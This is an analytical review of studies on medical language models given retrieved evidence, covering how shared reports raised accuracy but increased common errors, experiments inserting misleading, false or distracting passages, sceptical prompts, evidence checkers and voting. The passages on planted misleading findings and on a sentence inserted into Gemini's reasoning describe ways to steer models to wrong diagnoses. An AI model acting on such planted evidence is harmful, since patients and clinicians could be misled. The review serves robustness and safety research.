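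The journal version defends the choice on the ground that a fifth option for the case questions would have been artificial. A fifth option was unnecessary, because M depends only on the options each question has. If the other two questions resemble question 9, there are 156 correct majorities without reports and 152 with them, which is still a loss of four.

Agreement increased on 106 questions. The majority with reports was right on 95 of these and wrong on 11 (10%). On the other 63 questions, where agreement fell or stayed the same, the majority was wrong on nine (14%). Up to three of those nine are the questions with E as the answer, so there may be no real difference between the two rates. A doctor who knew that the reports had brought the models closer together would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether they were right.

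Not all of the 11 questions are cases of harm either. On case question 1, the report helped, raising the number of correct models from zero to seven. The most popular wrong answer also rose, from 19 votes to 22, and the question still counts as agreement on an error. The report does seem to have done harm on case question 5, where the right option had the most votes without it. With the report, 22 models chose a wrong option, and the number credited with the right answer fell from 15 to six.

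### A larger share of the errors became common errors

The averages give a rough count of the wrong answers that matched the panel's most popular wrong answer. Without reports, 16 questions had a wrong majority, with an average M of 0.48, or about 260 votes. With reports, 20 questions did, with an average M of 0.53, or about 360 votes. The averages for the two question sets, which are not quite consistent with the pooled ones, give about 220 and 380 votes.

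Over the same comparison, the total number of wrong answers fell from 1,477 to 1,082, so the share that matched a wrong majority rose from roughly one in six to one in three. Neither the questions with E as the answer nor the disputed scoring has a large enough effect to cancel that increase, although the increase depends on only a few questions.

The study measures shared errors only indirectly. The reports removed many errors that individual models made alone, but the number of errors shared by most of the panel rose somewhat. A second opinion from another model is therefore less useful than the rise in accuracy suggests.

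Farajiamiri and colleagues did not calculate how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option, a measure used on general question sets. This rate cannot be calculated from averages because it requires each model's answer to each question.

### The questions that defeated the panel

Farajiamiri and colleagues also searched for cases of strong agreement on a wrong answer. They required an M of at least 0.8 (at least 28 models) and an R below 0.4. The second condition only establishes that the popular answer was wrong, because if 28 models choose a wrong option, at most six can be right. Three case questions qualified, and one of them did so both with and without the report.

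| Case question | Evidence | Models choosing the most popular answer | Models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Report | 28 | 0 |
| 60 | Report | 28 | 5 |
| 65 | None | 32 | 1 |
| 65 | Report | 28 | 1 |

Question 65 describes a patient with two lesions, one of them in the lung, where a biopsy showed adenocarcinoma from the digestive tract. Most models chose a chest wall metastasis of rectal cancer, but the keyed answer is encapsulated fat necrosis, which is benign. In the preprint, Farajiamiri and colleagues attribute the error to the framing of the question. They argue that the models treated the question as being about the biopsied lesion and so ruled out anything benign. The report cannot have caused this error, since more models made it without the report. Four models switched from the majority answer when given the report, but the number of correct answers did not change.

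In question 60, a patient with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, develops low blood pressure immediately after major orthopaedic surgery, and a CT scan shows filling defects in the arteries of both lungs. Most models chose an ordinary blood clot, but the keyed answer is tumour tissue that has travelled to the lungs. Farajiamiri and colleagues attribute the error to base rates, since clots are the more common explanation after an operation, and note that the description contained nothing to distinguish a clot from a tumour. If so, no reader could have worked out the keyed answer from the text, and a clot was the sensible choice. The fault then lies in how a case with images was turned into a written question.

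Base rates don't fully explain this result. They are the same with and without a report, but question 60 met the criteria for a coordinated failure only when the models had a report. The report may have strengthened the models' preference for a clot, or a single extra vote may have been enough to reach the threshold.

None of the 34 models chose the keyed answer to question 59, and no explanation has been published. The keyed answer should be checked. The same set includes the question about the boy with scoliosis and nosebleeds, on which all 25 of the earlier models were marked wrong, possibly because of an error in the key.

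The largest drop in the study was on a board question outside these three, where R fell by 0.74, meaning 25 fewer models answered correctly. The question started in the middle band, so at most 27 models were right without the report and at most two with it. It is not among the coordinated failures, either because the wrong answers were spread over several options or because they went to option E, which the calculation of M left out. Most models were right without the report, so an existing habit cannot explain the failure, whereas it could for questions 60 and 65. This is the strongest sign in the study that a report misled the panel, but the preprint discusses only questions 60 and 65 as examples.

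Even so, when the models strongly agreed, they were usually right. With reports, R was 0.8 or more on about 122 questions, and at least 28 models agreed on a wrong answer on three others, so about one strong agreement in 40 was wrong. Without reports, about one in 85 was wrong. This difference could be chance, because it rests on three wrong agreements with reports and one without. But strong agreement was much more common with reports, so a doctor would have had less reason to look further.

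Farajiamiri and colleagues also found that M and R are closely correlated (0.88 without reports and 0.87 with them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank). The correlation follows mostly from how the two are defined, because M and R should be the same number whenever the majority is right, as it was on about nine questions in ten. The median M is more useful. With reports, it was 0.97 when the majority was right and 0.59 when it was wrong, so a narrow majority was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

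Answer length was no such warning sign. With reports, the median was 660 tokens for right answers and 668 for wrong ones.

### Raw passages compared with a written report

In the journal version, 15 of the models also answered the questions with plain passages from Radiopaedia. This test comes closer than the main comparison to showing which part of the pipeline is responsible for the results.

| Median for 15 models | No evidence | Plain passages | Written report |
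|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| M | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The entropy values cannot be compared with those of the full panel, because one dissenting model raises entropy more in a smaller group (to 0.24 among 15 models).

On average, the passages raised M by 0.04 and R by 0.02, but only the rise in M was statistically significant. The written report then added 0.03 to each, and both gains were significant. Farajiamiri and colleagues conclude that access to the source makes models agree, while writing up the evidence makes more of them correct.

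The data support a weaker version of this claim. Gains in R of 0.02 (P = 0.09) and 0.03 (P = 0.003) are too similar to show that one step works and the other doesn't. The written report also differs from the passages in more than the writing, because RaR searches repeatedly and looks up every answer option by name. Either difference could account for the extra right answers.

The result for plain passages still matters because most medical systems use them. Plain passages made the 15 models more alike without clearly making them more accurate, as would be expected if retrieval homogenised models with little benefit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rise in R was 0.02 and narrowly missed significance.

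### How serious were the errors?

Two radiologists and a senior trainee, who did not know which options the models had chosen, judged how much harm each wrong option could do if a clinician accepted it as the diagnosis. They rated an option as high severity if it could plausibly lead to substantial harm, a major delay or badly inappropriate treatment, and as moderate severity if it could lead to a delay or poorer treatment with limited or reversible effects.

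According to the preprint's abstract, 72% of "572 incorrect outputs" were of moderate or high severity. But the models gave 1,477 wrong answers without reports and 1,082 with them. The figure 572 equals the number of wrong options in the two question sets, three for each of the 104 case questions and four for each of the 65 board questions (312 + 260 = 572). The supplement confirms that wrong options were counted as outputs. For case question 1, it lists three incorrect outputs, although all 34 models were wrong without the report and 27 were wrong with it.

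The 72% therefore describes the options that the question writers offered, and would be the same if the models had never made a dangerous mistake. Describing the models' errors would require weighting each wrong option by the number of models that chose it, separately for answers with and without reports. Without this weighting, the study cannot show whether the errors that remain after retrieval are more or less harmful than those it removes.

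The journal version revises the severity figures, with 75% of the options now rated moderate or high, but still refers to 572 incorrect model outputs. The raters agreed little more than would be expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02 in the preprint and 0.18 in the journal version. Farajiamiri and colleagues now call the severity analysis exploratory. Whether a wrong diagnosis harms a patient depends on what happens next, such as whether a biopsy would reveal the mistake, and the questions do not include that information.

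### What one shared report cannot separate

The 34 models were compared only without evidence and with identical evidence. Giving each model its own search and report would have shown how much of the extra agreement came from having evidence at all and how much from having the same evidence. The models could have converged because they learned the same true facts. It is also unclear how much of the rise in shared errors came from the identical evidence. Some of it would probably remain if every model read a different report, because the same questions would still be difficult.

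The journal version acknowledges much of this. It replaces the preprint's description of "agentic" reasoning with a "shared-evidence" condition, since the tested models did no searching or planning of their own.

The models also did not receive an irrelevant report of the same length. Such a report would have shown how much answers change merely because the prompt is longer and contains medical text.

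An easier check was also possible, though Farajiamiri and colleagues did not make it. The radiologist who worked with Wind and colleagues had already judged which reports were relevant, and accepted 46% of those for the case questions. If the wrong majorities and the collapses occurred mostly on questions with rejected reports, poor evidence would be the likely cause. If they were spread evenly, the questions themselves or habits the models share would be more likely.

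The researchers also did not knowingly give the models any false reports. Any misleading reports came from a poor search or summary, and the published results do not identify them.

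## Experiments with misleading or conflicting evidence

In some experiments, researchers wrote, altered or inserted the evidence themselves, so they knew what was wrong with it and could measure how far each model followed it.

Evidence can mislead in several ways. For the woman with the liver lesion in the invented case, a search could return any of these:

| Kind of evidence | What the search might return |
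|---|---|
| Off topic | An article on the side effects of the contraceptive pill |
| Outdated | Old advice that every woman with focal nodular hyperplasia must stop taking the pill |
| Contradictory | One article that describes the scar as bright on T2-weighted images and another that describes it as dark |
| False | An article that gives the wrong colour for the scar |
| True but incomplete | A correct description of fibrolamellar carcinoma that omits the colour of its scar |

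### One distracting sentence

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). Several of these researchers had also built RaR, and 169 of the questions are the ones they used to test it. The other 31 are new and come from Radiopaedia's case pages. The panel differs from the earlier panel of 34 because it includes only models that a hospital could download and run, so it has no GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

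Each model answered each question under six conditions. In one, it received a radiologist's note, typically two sentences long, explaining why the right answer was right. Before any model ran, the radiologist also marked which options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A wrong answer is a high-risk error if the radiologist had marked that option. "Dangerous overconfidence" means that the model also kept making high-risk errors when the researchers repeated the question, up to 20 times.

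| Evidence given | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's note | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Note plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Plain Radiopaedia passages | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| RaR report | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many passages as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The 94.1% figure is an upper bound because the radiologist could see the answers when writing the notes. It measures whether models can use a correct explanation, but gives little evidence about whether a search would find one.

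In the third condition, which the researchers call "conflict evidence", models see the same note with one added sentence. There is little conflict, because the researchers ruled out any sentence that made the question ambiguous or the right answer wrong. For example, one question is about which statement on treating narrowed leg arteries reflects current guidelines. According to the note, guidelines recommend two anti-clotting drugs after a stent. The added sentence is that the recommended length of treatment may vary with the type of stent, which is compatible with the answer. This condition therefore tests whether a loosely relevant remark distracts models, not what they do with a false passage.

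On average the remark did little harm. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points, and high-risk errors rose by about 60 across 6,800 answers. But roughly half of that rise came from three questions. On question 52, a cancer case, 31 of the 34 models made a high-risk error without evidence, and only one did with the note. When the remark was added, 18 did, which reversed more than half of the improvement. The count combines all the high-risk options for a question, so the 18 models may not all have chosen the same one, though questions in this set have fewer than two such options on average.

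Wind and colleagues grouped models into four trios and counted how often all three members chose the same wrong option. In three of the four trios, this happened more often with plain Radiopaedia passages than without evidence. The trio of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 had 171 correct majority votes without evidence and 174 with the passages. However, 14 of its 29 errors were unanimous without evidence, compared with 18 of 26 with the passages. These numbers are small, but they are in line with the results from the earlier radiology panel.

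On two questions, at least 31 of the 34 models made a high-risk error without evidence. With RaR reports, this happened on at least nine questions, even though the overall rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 10.3%. The reports removed many scattered errors but led almost every model to make high-risk errors on a few more questions. The panel of models is largely different from the one in the earlier finding, but this is not independent confirmation because the pipeline and most of the questions are the same. The nine questions also include question 59, whose answer key is in doubt.

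Wind and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety diverge. Their averages support this only weakly, because high-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of all errors in every condition, so fewer errors mostly meant fewer high-risk ones. The risk labels are also uncertain, since one radiologist marked 33% of the options as high-risk and a second marked 69%. The concentration of errors on particular questions supports their concern better than the averages do.

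Model size mattered much less once the answer was in the note. Without evidence, Llama-3-8B scored 70% and DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger, scored 88%. With the note and its distracting sentence, they scored 93% and 96%.

### Findings that favour the wrong diagnosis

A sentence that supports a specific wrong answer is a harder test. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted such sentences into patients' histories. The inserted text was a clinical finding rather than a retrieved passage, so the experiment most closely resembles retrieval from the patient's own records.

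The benchmark has 1,050 cases from published case reports. Each case has ten possible diagnoses and about 26 observations, which the model sees one at a time. After each observation, the model either waits or commits to a diagnosis, which ends the case. Three other language models had agreed on the earliest observation that singles out the right diagnosis, which was on average the 21st.

For each case, the researchers picked one wrong diagnosis as the target and had two findings written, one that strongly favours it and one that weakly favours it. They inserted a finding early in the case, just before the decisive observation or just after it. The three models then checked whether the decisive observation was still decisive. In 553 cases they agreed that it was, and the researchers selected 318 of these for the experiment.

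In one case, a man has hearing loss caused by a fungus ball in the middle ear. The inserted finding is a flat result on a test of eardrum movement, which suggests fluid behind the eardrum, a much more common problem. The next observation, a tissue sample full of fungal threads, establishes the diagnosis. The flat result could occur in this patient, and it misleads only if the model stops before considering the tissue sample.

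The table shows, in percentage points, how much more harm the strong finding did than the weak one. The first three columns are for early insertion. Feng and colleagues do not compare either one with a case that has no inserted finding, so the figures do not measure the full effect of a misleading finding.

| Model | Rise in probability given to the target | Rise in target diagnoses | Fall in accuracy | Fall in correct diagnoses ranked first, late insertion |
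|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 24.0 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 33.2 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.3 | 34.2 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.2 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 15.3 |

The early finding still had some influence after the models had seen every observation, including the decisive one. All nine gave the target a probability 4 to 13 points higher after the strong version than after the weak one. The strong finding also did harm when it was inserted late. In the last column, it displaced the right diagnosis from first place more often than the weak one did, even though the models had already received enough evidence to exclude the target. The early and late columns measure different outcomes, so they do not show which position is worse.

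This experiment comes closest to showing that models move to the same wrong answer, because every model had the same target diagnosis in each case. The rate of target diagnoses rose by 22 to 35 points in eight of the nine models. In a separate comparison using strong misleading evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash committed to the target in 66.4% of cases before the corrective evidence arrived, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 54.4%. Since these figures add up to more than 100%, the two models must have given the same wrong diagnosis in at least a fifth of the cases, where a doctor using one to check the other would have seen them agree.

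More capable models did not resist misleading evidence better. Among the four Qwen3 models, the fall in accuracy grew with size, from 1.0 point at 8 billion parameters to 19.6 at 235 billion. The smallest had little accuracy to lose, since it committed to a diagnosis before the decisive observation in 99% of ordinary cases and was right about 11% of the time, close to chance with ten options. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of target diagnoses in the separate five-model comparison, 27.4%. It also gave no diagnosis in 60% of ordinary cases, so part of its resistance may be a tendency not to commit to a diagnosis.

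Feng and colleagues also tested text with no diagnostic value by either repeating an earlier observation or inserting an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on sunny weather, at the same point in a case. The model's next response differed between these two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Reordering the observations that came before the decisive one changed the final outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons. Models this unstable will change some answers after any insertion, so there is good reason to compare a strong finding with a weak one inserted in the same place.

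### False passages and a five-step test

When a model gives a wrong answer after reading a false passage, it may have believed the passage or it may simply not have known better. A right answer is equally hard to interpret. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tried to separate these cases with a prompt that makes the model work through five steps:

1. State the answer that the passage implies.
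2. State the answer that the model would give from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the claim responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The questions cover general knowledge, and the main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the harshest test, 500 questions came with a passage that asserted the most common misconception about the subject, for example that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Gemini answered 15% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 62% with the five steps. The researchers did not run these questions without a passage, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers under the ordinary prompt Gemini would have given anyway.

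The probability argument used a hypothetical panel that shared one report and had 20% accuracy whenever that report was misleading. Given the 15% figure, a single, confidently false passage seems able to push accuracy that low, at least in one model on popular misconceptions.

Less extreme passages did not have the same effect. Chen and colleagues also took 2,250 questions with their normal passages and had Gemini alter each passage in one of four ways: attributing a fact to the wrong person or thing (a name swap), inserting a contradiction, shifting the dates or adding distracting text.

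| Alteration | No passage | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that warns of conflicts | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 43.7% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Contradiction | 40.7% | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Shifted dates | 50.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting text | 44.4% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |

Accuracy was 84.9% with the original passages and the ordinary prompt, so the alterations lowered it by about 22 points on average. Gemini still did better with an altered passage than with none, presumably because much of the useful text survived. Its accuracy stayed above 50%, so a majority vote among many similar models could correct the errors if the models did not all fail on the same questions. Chen and colleagues did not check whether they did.

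A plain warning to override the passage when it conflicts with established facts recovered much of the loss from name swaps and contradictions, and the five steps recovered more. Neither made a statistically significant difference for shifted dates or distracting text. That is discouraging for medicine, where an expert-reviewed source is unlikely to contain swapped names but may well be out of date or off topic.

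To test whether the model's written steps determined its answer, the researchers inserted a sentence into them saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy on the altered passages fell from 78% to 28%, so its answers did depend on the steps. The same sentence changed the accuracy of three Claude models very little, although the five steps had raised their accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The written reasoning may therefore not be what improved Claude's answers, and a doctor who read it to learn why the model rejected a passage could be misled. The second step is also flawed, because the model states its "own" answer after it has seen the passage.

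When given altered passages under the ordinary prompt, the Claude models were correct 76% to 79% of the time, compared with 63% for Gemini. This gap may be due more to the passages than to the models, because Gemini wrote the passages and they may fool Gemini most. Capability made little difference among the Claude models. Haiku, the smallest, scored 79.0% and Opus, the largest, scored 79.4%.

### Abstracts that contradict each other

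In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) used real contradictions from the medical literature instead of invented ones. They took 1,476 medicines from the website of Australia's medicines regulator and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and what side effects it has. The regulator's patient leaflets supplied the reference answers. For evidence, they searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025.

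Five models answered each question from five abstracts. In one condition, these were the abstracts that best matched the question, with some preference for recent ones. In another, they were the abstracts that a classifier scored as contradicting the others most, and in a third, the ones it scored as contradicting the others least.

The models performed worst with the most contradictory abstracts. Javadi and colleagues report that the main score was 18.2% lower on average than with the best-matching abstracts, but the drop calculated from their published scores for the five models is about 12%. Contradiction seems to account for only about a quarter of that drop, since the score also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts. That 9% fall probably occurred because abstracts chosen for how much or how little they contradict one another often fit the question less well.

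The score is also a poor guide to safety because it counts the words an answer shares with the leaflet. A correct answer in different words scores badly, and a dangerous one can score well by copying most of the right words. For the same reason, the score cannot show whether two models gave the same wrong advice. Mixtral scored highest with well-matched abstracts but lost the most, about 20%, while Falcon3 lost only 4%, so the strongest performer was again not protected.

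The experiment used abstracts from different years but had no condition comparing old ones with new ones, so it provides limited evidence about the effect of outdated sources. The shifted dates in Chen and colleagues' study are not a close substitute, because they are invented errors in general-knowledge passages. Neither study replaced a current guideline with the version it superseded, which is the situation a hospital would face if it forgot to update its collection. Javadi and colleagues found that the classifier scored recent abstracts as contradictory more often than those from before 2000. If the classifier is right, discarding old papers would not remove the contradictions.

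### Accurate answers that mislead

All the experiments so far have a right answer to score against, but a patient who types a question into a search engine often needs something else, such as a sense of how worried to be. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can leave a patient with a false impression even when every sentence is faithful to its sources.

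One study tested two services that answer from retrieved web pages, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, with 178 health queries, 39 of them about 13 diagnoses that are disputed in the medical literature. When the query was just the name of the condition, every answer from both services mentioned the dispute. For queries about the condition's symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did. People who ask about symptoms have usually accepted that the condition exists, so they most need to learn that doctors disagree.

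The other 139 queries covered 28 medical procedures. Asking why a procedure is safe and asking why it is dangerous led to largely different sources. On average, about one in six of the pages Google cited for either question appeared in both answers, compared with about one in three for Perplexity. Queries about complications typically returned a list. Google gave figures on how often the complications occur for 4% of these queries and Perplexity for 5%. Google mentioned the procedure's benefits for 6% and Perplexity for 10%.

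In one example, a woman with cancer asks whether she should have a double mastectomy. The answer cited a source for the claim that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. The source does describe that wish, but it also makes clear that removing both breasts offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. Because the answer left this out, a patient could reasonably conclude that the larger operation is safer.

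This answer would pass a check that each sentence matches its citation, and a second model that read only the selected lines would also accept it. The omission resembles the missing scar colour in the liver case, except that here the source contained the decisive detail and the system left it out.

Both services omitted the dispute more often when the query took the condition for granted, so the weakness isn't limited to one company. Wong and colleagues do not report whether the two services failed on the same conditions, and they did not rank the services by the strength of their models. They used GPT-4o to label most of the answers, with spot checks. Their results show that the answers left out important context, but they did not test what patients understood, so it is a plausible inference rather than a finding that the answers misled patients. Both services have probably changed since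 the tests, which used a Perplexity model from the Llama 3.1 generation.

Because a question's wording can affect the answer, a frightened patient who asks two services the same slanted question may get two slanted answers and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### The cost of trusting evidence less

Making models more sceptical of what they read could lead them to discount evidence that would correct their errors. Question 60, the bone cancer case that most of the earlier panel mistook for an ordinary blood clot, is also in the 200-question set and illustrates this risk. Without evidence, 28 of the 34 models made a high-risk error on it. Four did so with the radiologist's note and six with plain Radiopaedia passages, but all 34 did so with the RaR report.

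The models followed the evidence whether it was correct or misleading. If they had ignored it, they would have avoided the damage from the RaR report, but 28 models would have kept the dangerous answer, which a good note corrected in 24 of them. Scepticism helps a model most when its own knowledge is right and the evidence is wrong, but hospitals add retrieval mainly for questions on which the model's knowledge is missing or out of date.

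Chen and colleagues found that the five-step sceptical prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on altered passages from 63.0% to 78.1% and lowered it on the original passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. They call the two prompts tied on an average that gives good and bad passages equal weight, but few real collections are half wrong. If a share q of the passages is bad, the sceptical prompt gains 15.1 × q points and loses 17.7 × (1 − q), so it improves overall accuracy only when q is above about 54%.

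| Share of passages that are bad | Ordinary prompt | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.8% | 67.7% |
| 20% | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| 54% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

At a share of 5%, the sceptical prompt lowers accuracy by 16 points. A hospital might still accept that if the errors it prevents were more than about 22 times as harmful as the ones it causes. These numbers come from one model and general-knowledge questions, and one is odd because the five-step prompt did better with altered passages than with intact ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that altered passages still contained usable evidence and that their scoring may have credited partial answers. The exact break-even point is therefore unreliable, but the direction of the trade-off is what one would expect.

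A model could avoid the dilemma if it could tell which passages to distrust. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Gemini rate how strongly each altered passage contradicted its current answer, then running the five steps only on the 30% of questions with the clearest conflict. Accuracy was 68.5%, compared with the roughly 67.5% expected from choosing 30% of the questions at random.

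## Tests of evidence checks and varied sources

The five-step prompt asks a model to question its evidence while it answers. Other safeguards repair the evidence before the model reads it, or use software afterwards to combine several answers and decide whether to show one. Researchers have tested all three kinds, but mostly for their effect on accuracy. Few have checked whether different models still make the same mistakes.

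### Repairing evidence before a model reads it

The filter that Kim and colleagues trained removes irrelevant passages but cannot supply a missing fact. *From Retrieval to Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MedRGAG, which is meant to do both. It searches medical textbooks and Wikipedia, takes the same number of passages from each, and keeps the best five. GPT-4o-mini summarizes the points in these that are relevant to the question and lists important knowledge that is still missing. Llama-3.1-8B uses that list to write five background texts. GPT-4o-mini then picks the best five of the ten texts for the answering model to read.

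Li and colleagues tested MedRGAG on 7,663 medical questions from five sets. The table compares its average accuracy with that of MedRAG, which uses only retrieved text, and MedGENIE, which uses only text written by a model.

| Answering model | No added text | MedRAG | MedGENIE | MedRGAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 62.4% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
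| Ministral-8B | 56.9% | 59.8% | 66.1% | 69.3% |

The paper's headline gains of 12.5% over MedRAG and 4.5% over MedGENIE are relative, equivalent to about 8 and 3 percentage points. It also describes the gain over unaided models as more than 15% "absolute", but its own figures give about 9 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from the texts that Llama generated. On questions in the style of the US licensing examination, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.4% unaided, 63.5% with retrieved passages only, 72.9% with generated texts only and 75.6% with both. MedRGAG therefore works largely by supplying one model with information that another learned in training. That would explain why Llama gained least, since the texts it was given came from a copy of itself.

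The best and worst of the three answering models were almost ten points apart without added text and two points apart with MedRGAG. This would help a hospital that changes models, but the models may now also share Llama's errors. In the liver case, Llama would have to supply the colour of the scar in fibrolamellar carcinoma. If it wrote the wrong colour, all three models could read it, and a doctor who wanted to check it would find no source. Li and colleagues also found that standard ranking software tends to rank model-written texts above retrieved ones, so filtering with it may not remove such errors.

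### Training a model to check support

Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Grounded Evidence Verification*, trained a small model to judge whether evidence supports a claim about a particular patient. The model received the findings section of the patient's chest X-ray report, a claim that a condition was present or absent, and one or two sentences of evidence from Radiopaedia. The correct answer came from the report's concluding section. The researchers left out cases whose findings named the condition outright.

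The training examples were built by rule, without experts labelling each one. An example counts as supported only if the evidence fits the claim and the claim is true of the patient. If a patient does not have a collapsed lung, the claim that one is present counts as unsupported, even when it is paired with a sentence describing the signs of a collapsed lung. Other unsupported examples use sentences that are on the right topic but don't show whether the claim is true.

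The main score, AUROC, is the percent chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen supported example above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| What the checker received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Findings, evidence and claim | 97.4 |
| The same, with evidence from articles not used in training | 97.2 |
| Evidence and claim, without the patient's findings | 82.6 |
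| Findings and claim, without evidence | 59.9 |
| Findings and claim, with evidence swapped between examples | 55.6 |

The collapse after the swap shows that the checker depends on the evidence. A checker that only compared the sentence with the claim would also fail after a swap, so the collapse does not show that the checker uses information about the patient. The drop from 97.4 to 82.6 when the findings were missing is better evidence that it does.

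To reject the collapsed-lung example, the checker has to infer from the findings that the lung has not collapsed. This is partly diagnosis, so the checker will make diagnostic errors of its own. If a hospital used the same checker for every model in a panel, those errors would also be shared.

The checker also did worse on articles it had not seen. Its AUPRC, a stricter score that emphasises the relatively rare supported examples, fell from 87.8 to 74.2, and that of a version built on a smaller model fell from 82.2 to 35.9. Radiopaedia's editors revise its articles, so a hospital would have to keep re-testing a checker like this. The researchers chose the evidence by rule instead of running a real search, and they did not test whether the checker makes a clinical tool's answers more accurate.

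### Asking a model how strong the evidence is

A model could also give weak evidence less weight if it could identify it. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested for this ability in 22 downloadable models, using one-sentence clinical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for strength of evidence.

The study asked each model to name one of the four grades for each claim. It also trained a simple linear classifier to predict the grade from the model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, at the last word of the claim. The classifier was right for 47.1% of claims in the median model, while the models' stated grades were right for 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

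The gap is less impressive because nearly half of the 3,093 test claims were graded low, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5%, more than the classifier. Always giving the same answer does not raise AUROC, and the classifier's AUROC was 71.8, so the activations carry some information. But a classifier that only counted words and letter sequences in the claims reached 78.9, and adding the activations did not improve it. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance. He concludes that the signal comes largely from vocabulary.

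Missing information could also explain the models' poor stated grades. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automatic database of trials, and their grades reflect how each trial's quality score ranked within that database. A model given one sentence about a trial has no access to that ranking. The study is good evidence against relying on a grade that a model assigns from a sentence alone, but weak evidence that models have information about the strength of evidence and leave it out of their stated grades. Where a guideline publishes its own grade, a system can pass that grade on with the passage.

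Another check is to make a model back each claim with a word-for-word quotation, which software can look up in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found that such quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of clinical claims, depending on the model. The quotations rarely contradicted the claims, but more often a claim went further than its quotation, for example by turning "should" into "must" or applying advice for diabetic patients to everyone. A lookup would catch an invented quotation but not a claim that overstates a real one.

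### Voting and declining to answer

Voting among medical models usually adds little to the accuracy of the best one. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), the three best models scored 83.4% by voting, 0.3 points above the best model alone. Panels of models from a single company did slightly worse than their best member, while five open models gained 3.3 points by voting.

Voting among models is more useful for deciding when not to answer. *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* tested six models on 226 questions. When the panel gave the most common answer, it answered 213 questions and got 31 wrong. When at least four models had to agree, it answered 182 and got 19 wrong. The stricter rule avoided 12 wrong answers but lost 19 right ones, which is worthwhile if a doctor can easily take over the withheld cases. All six models got the same eight questions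 wrong, all about images, so no voting rule could have answered them correctly.

A strict agreement rule would also have helped the 34-model radiology panel, even with shared reports. If the panel had answered only when at least 28 models agreed, it would have withheld 17 of its 20 wrong majority answers, along with about 27 right ones. But few hospitals will run 34 models on each case, and a small panel gives a much coarser measure of agreement.

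*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even highly accurate individual models often fail to abstain from medical questions when they are uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) found a similar weakness. GPT-4.1-mini could ask for another specialist on 894 hard questions but did so only three times, although it got about three-quarters of the questions wrong.

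Outside medicine, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of dissimilar models with other, equally capable panels. The dissimilar panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though usually by less than two per 100 questions. On the benchmark with the largest drop, their models split instead of agreeing on an error, so per 100 questions they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered.

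### Giving models different evidence

Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest, but did not test, varying the retrieval, combining several searches, or flagging weak and conflicting evidence before it reaches every model. No published medical experiment appears to have compared the same panel of models with shared evidence, with separate evidence and with none, though several come close.

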